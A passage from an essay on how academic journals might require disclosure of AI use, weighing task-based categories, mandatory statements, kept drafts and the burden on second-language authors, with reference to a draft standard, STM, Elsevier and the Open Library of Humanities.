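A draft international standard, *Towards a Global Reporting Standard for AI Disclosure* (Weaver, McNeice and colleagues, 2026), has the same difficulty. It proposes that authors disclose any use of AI that "substantively shapes or replaces human judgement". Authors would ask whether a reader or reviewer in their field would reasonably need to know about the use to assess the work. Several minor uses could together require disclosure, and so could a decision that an author handed to a model and later checked. These are good tests for interpretive work, and the draft notes that philosophers, for example, may regard language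 editing as substantive.

But the draft generally exempts spelling, grammar and polishing, as long as they don't affect meaning. That condition is correct, but an author has to check the edit to know whether it meets it. Someone who assumes that polishing is harmless will conclude in good faith that there is nothing to declare.

### Better statements and what they cost

One remedy is to report AI use task by task. In September 2025 STM, the international association of scientific, technical and medical publishers, issued its *Recommendations for a Classification of AI Use in Academic Manuscript Preparation*, which publishers can use as a basis for their own rules. Weaver and colleagues' draft standard lists 18 tasks, from generating ideas to editing the text, which is much more informative than the name of a tool. Yet none of the 18 is called interpretation or framing, so a historian whose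 explanation changed during editing would probably choose "editing or rewriting". Adding a category would help, and it would be little extra work for authors who already have to fill in the form, though Weaver and colleagues acknowledge that more detail could increase the burden on researchers.

Journals could also require a statement from everyone, including authors with nothing to declare. Readers would then know that an author had at least considered the question. Weaver and colleagues compare this to conflict-of-interest statements, which journals require even from authors without a conflict. They also list the objections that it singles out AI, creates work for authors and publishers, and may outlast its usefulness. One respondent to the Open Library of Humanities' consultation went further and proposed that all authors declare they had not used generative AI. Few could honestly sign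 such a declaration now that search engines and word processors include generative AI.

Neither form would reveal a change the author missed, but a record of drafts could. Elsevier recommends that authors keep the tool's logs, their prompts, its output, and evidence of their own editing, such as tracked changes. It expects them to provide documentation if an editor asks. A journal editor who compared the drafts from before and after the tool's changes could see that fear had become pride, even if the historian hadn't noticed. It would be more useful for the historian to compare them before submitting.

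Complete records would take a lot of work to keep and be tedious to read. A month of conversation with an AI could run to hundreds of pages, which few editors would have time to read, and might include confidential interviews or notes on letters that an archive hasn't cleared for publication. For interpretive argument, keeping only the last version before each round of AI editing would make more sense. An author could then check the abstract and conclusion against that version in perhaps an hour.

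None of the policies discussed here asks for the most relevant information, which is where the argument came from. A journal could add a question about it. For the farmer's letter, the answer might be:

> I wrote down the rent-book explanation before using an assistant. The assistant translated my article from Polish. I compared the translated conclusion with my draft and restored one "suggests".

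Readers learn much more from an account of how an assistant influenced a paper's argument than from the name of a model. But authors could lie in such an account, and they can also be wrong about what influenced them. Most people who wrote with autocomplete that favored one side denied that it had affected their argument. Journals should therefore ask about the order of events, such as what the author had written before opening the assistant, because dated drafts can confirm that. An author who got her explanation from a model could say so without disgrace if the evidence supports it, and describe how she tested it.

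All these schemes burden some authors more than others. Someone who writes easily in English may have nothing to declare, while a second-language author with an equally original argument has to disclose a translation and risk the penalty. Elsevier exempts assistive technology that authors use solely because of a disability, but has no similar exemption for language. It also asks that someone with a good understanding of both languages and the subject check a translation. An author who needs the tool because her English is weak may be unable to do this herself or to pay someone who can.

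Fourie argues that institutions should remove language barriers that keep out good evidence. A disclosure rule can restore some of the barriers that an AI assistant has removed. Everett worries that rejecting a sound article because its second-language author had help with English could amount to discrimination. The Open Library of Humanities reduces this risk by letting journals keep declarations between authors and editors, but then readers don't see them, and editors can also be prejudiced.

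Records could help such an author. If a detector flags her prose, a Polish draft that already contains the rent-book explanation is much better evidence of who made the argument than any detector score. A statement about the argument's origin would also distinguish her from an author who asked an AI for a finished article, which naming the tool can't do.

Journals could reduce the penalty further by collecting statements at submission and showing them to referees only after the referees have turned in their reports. Nobody seems to have tested whether a more specific statement gets a fairer reading. An editor could test this by sending referees the same article with a randomly chosen statement that either doesn't mention AI, only names the tool, or describes what the author wrote before using it. If referees marked down the detailed version as heavily as the one that only names the tool,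 authors would have little reason to give the detail.
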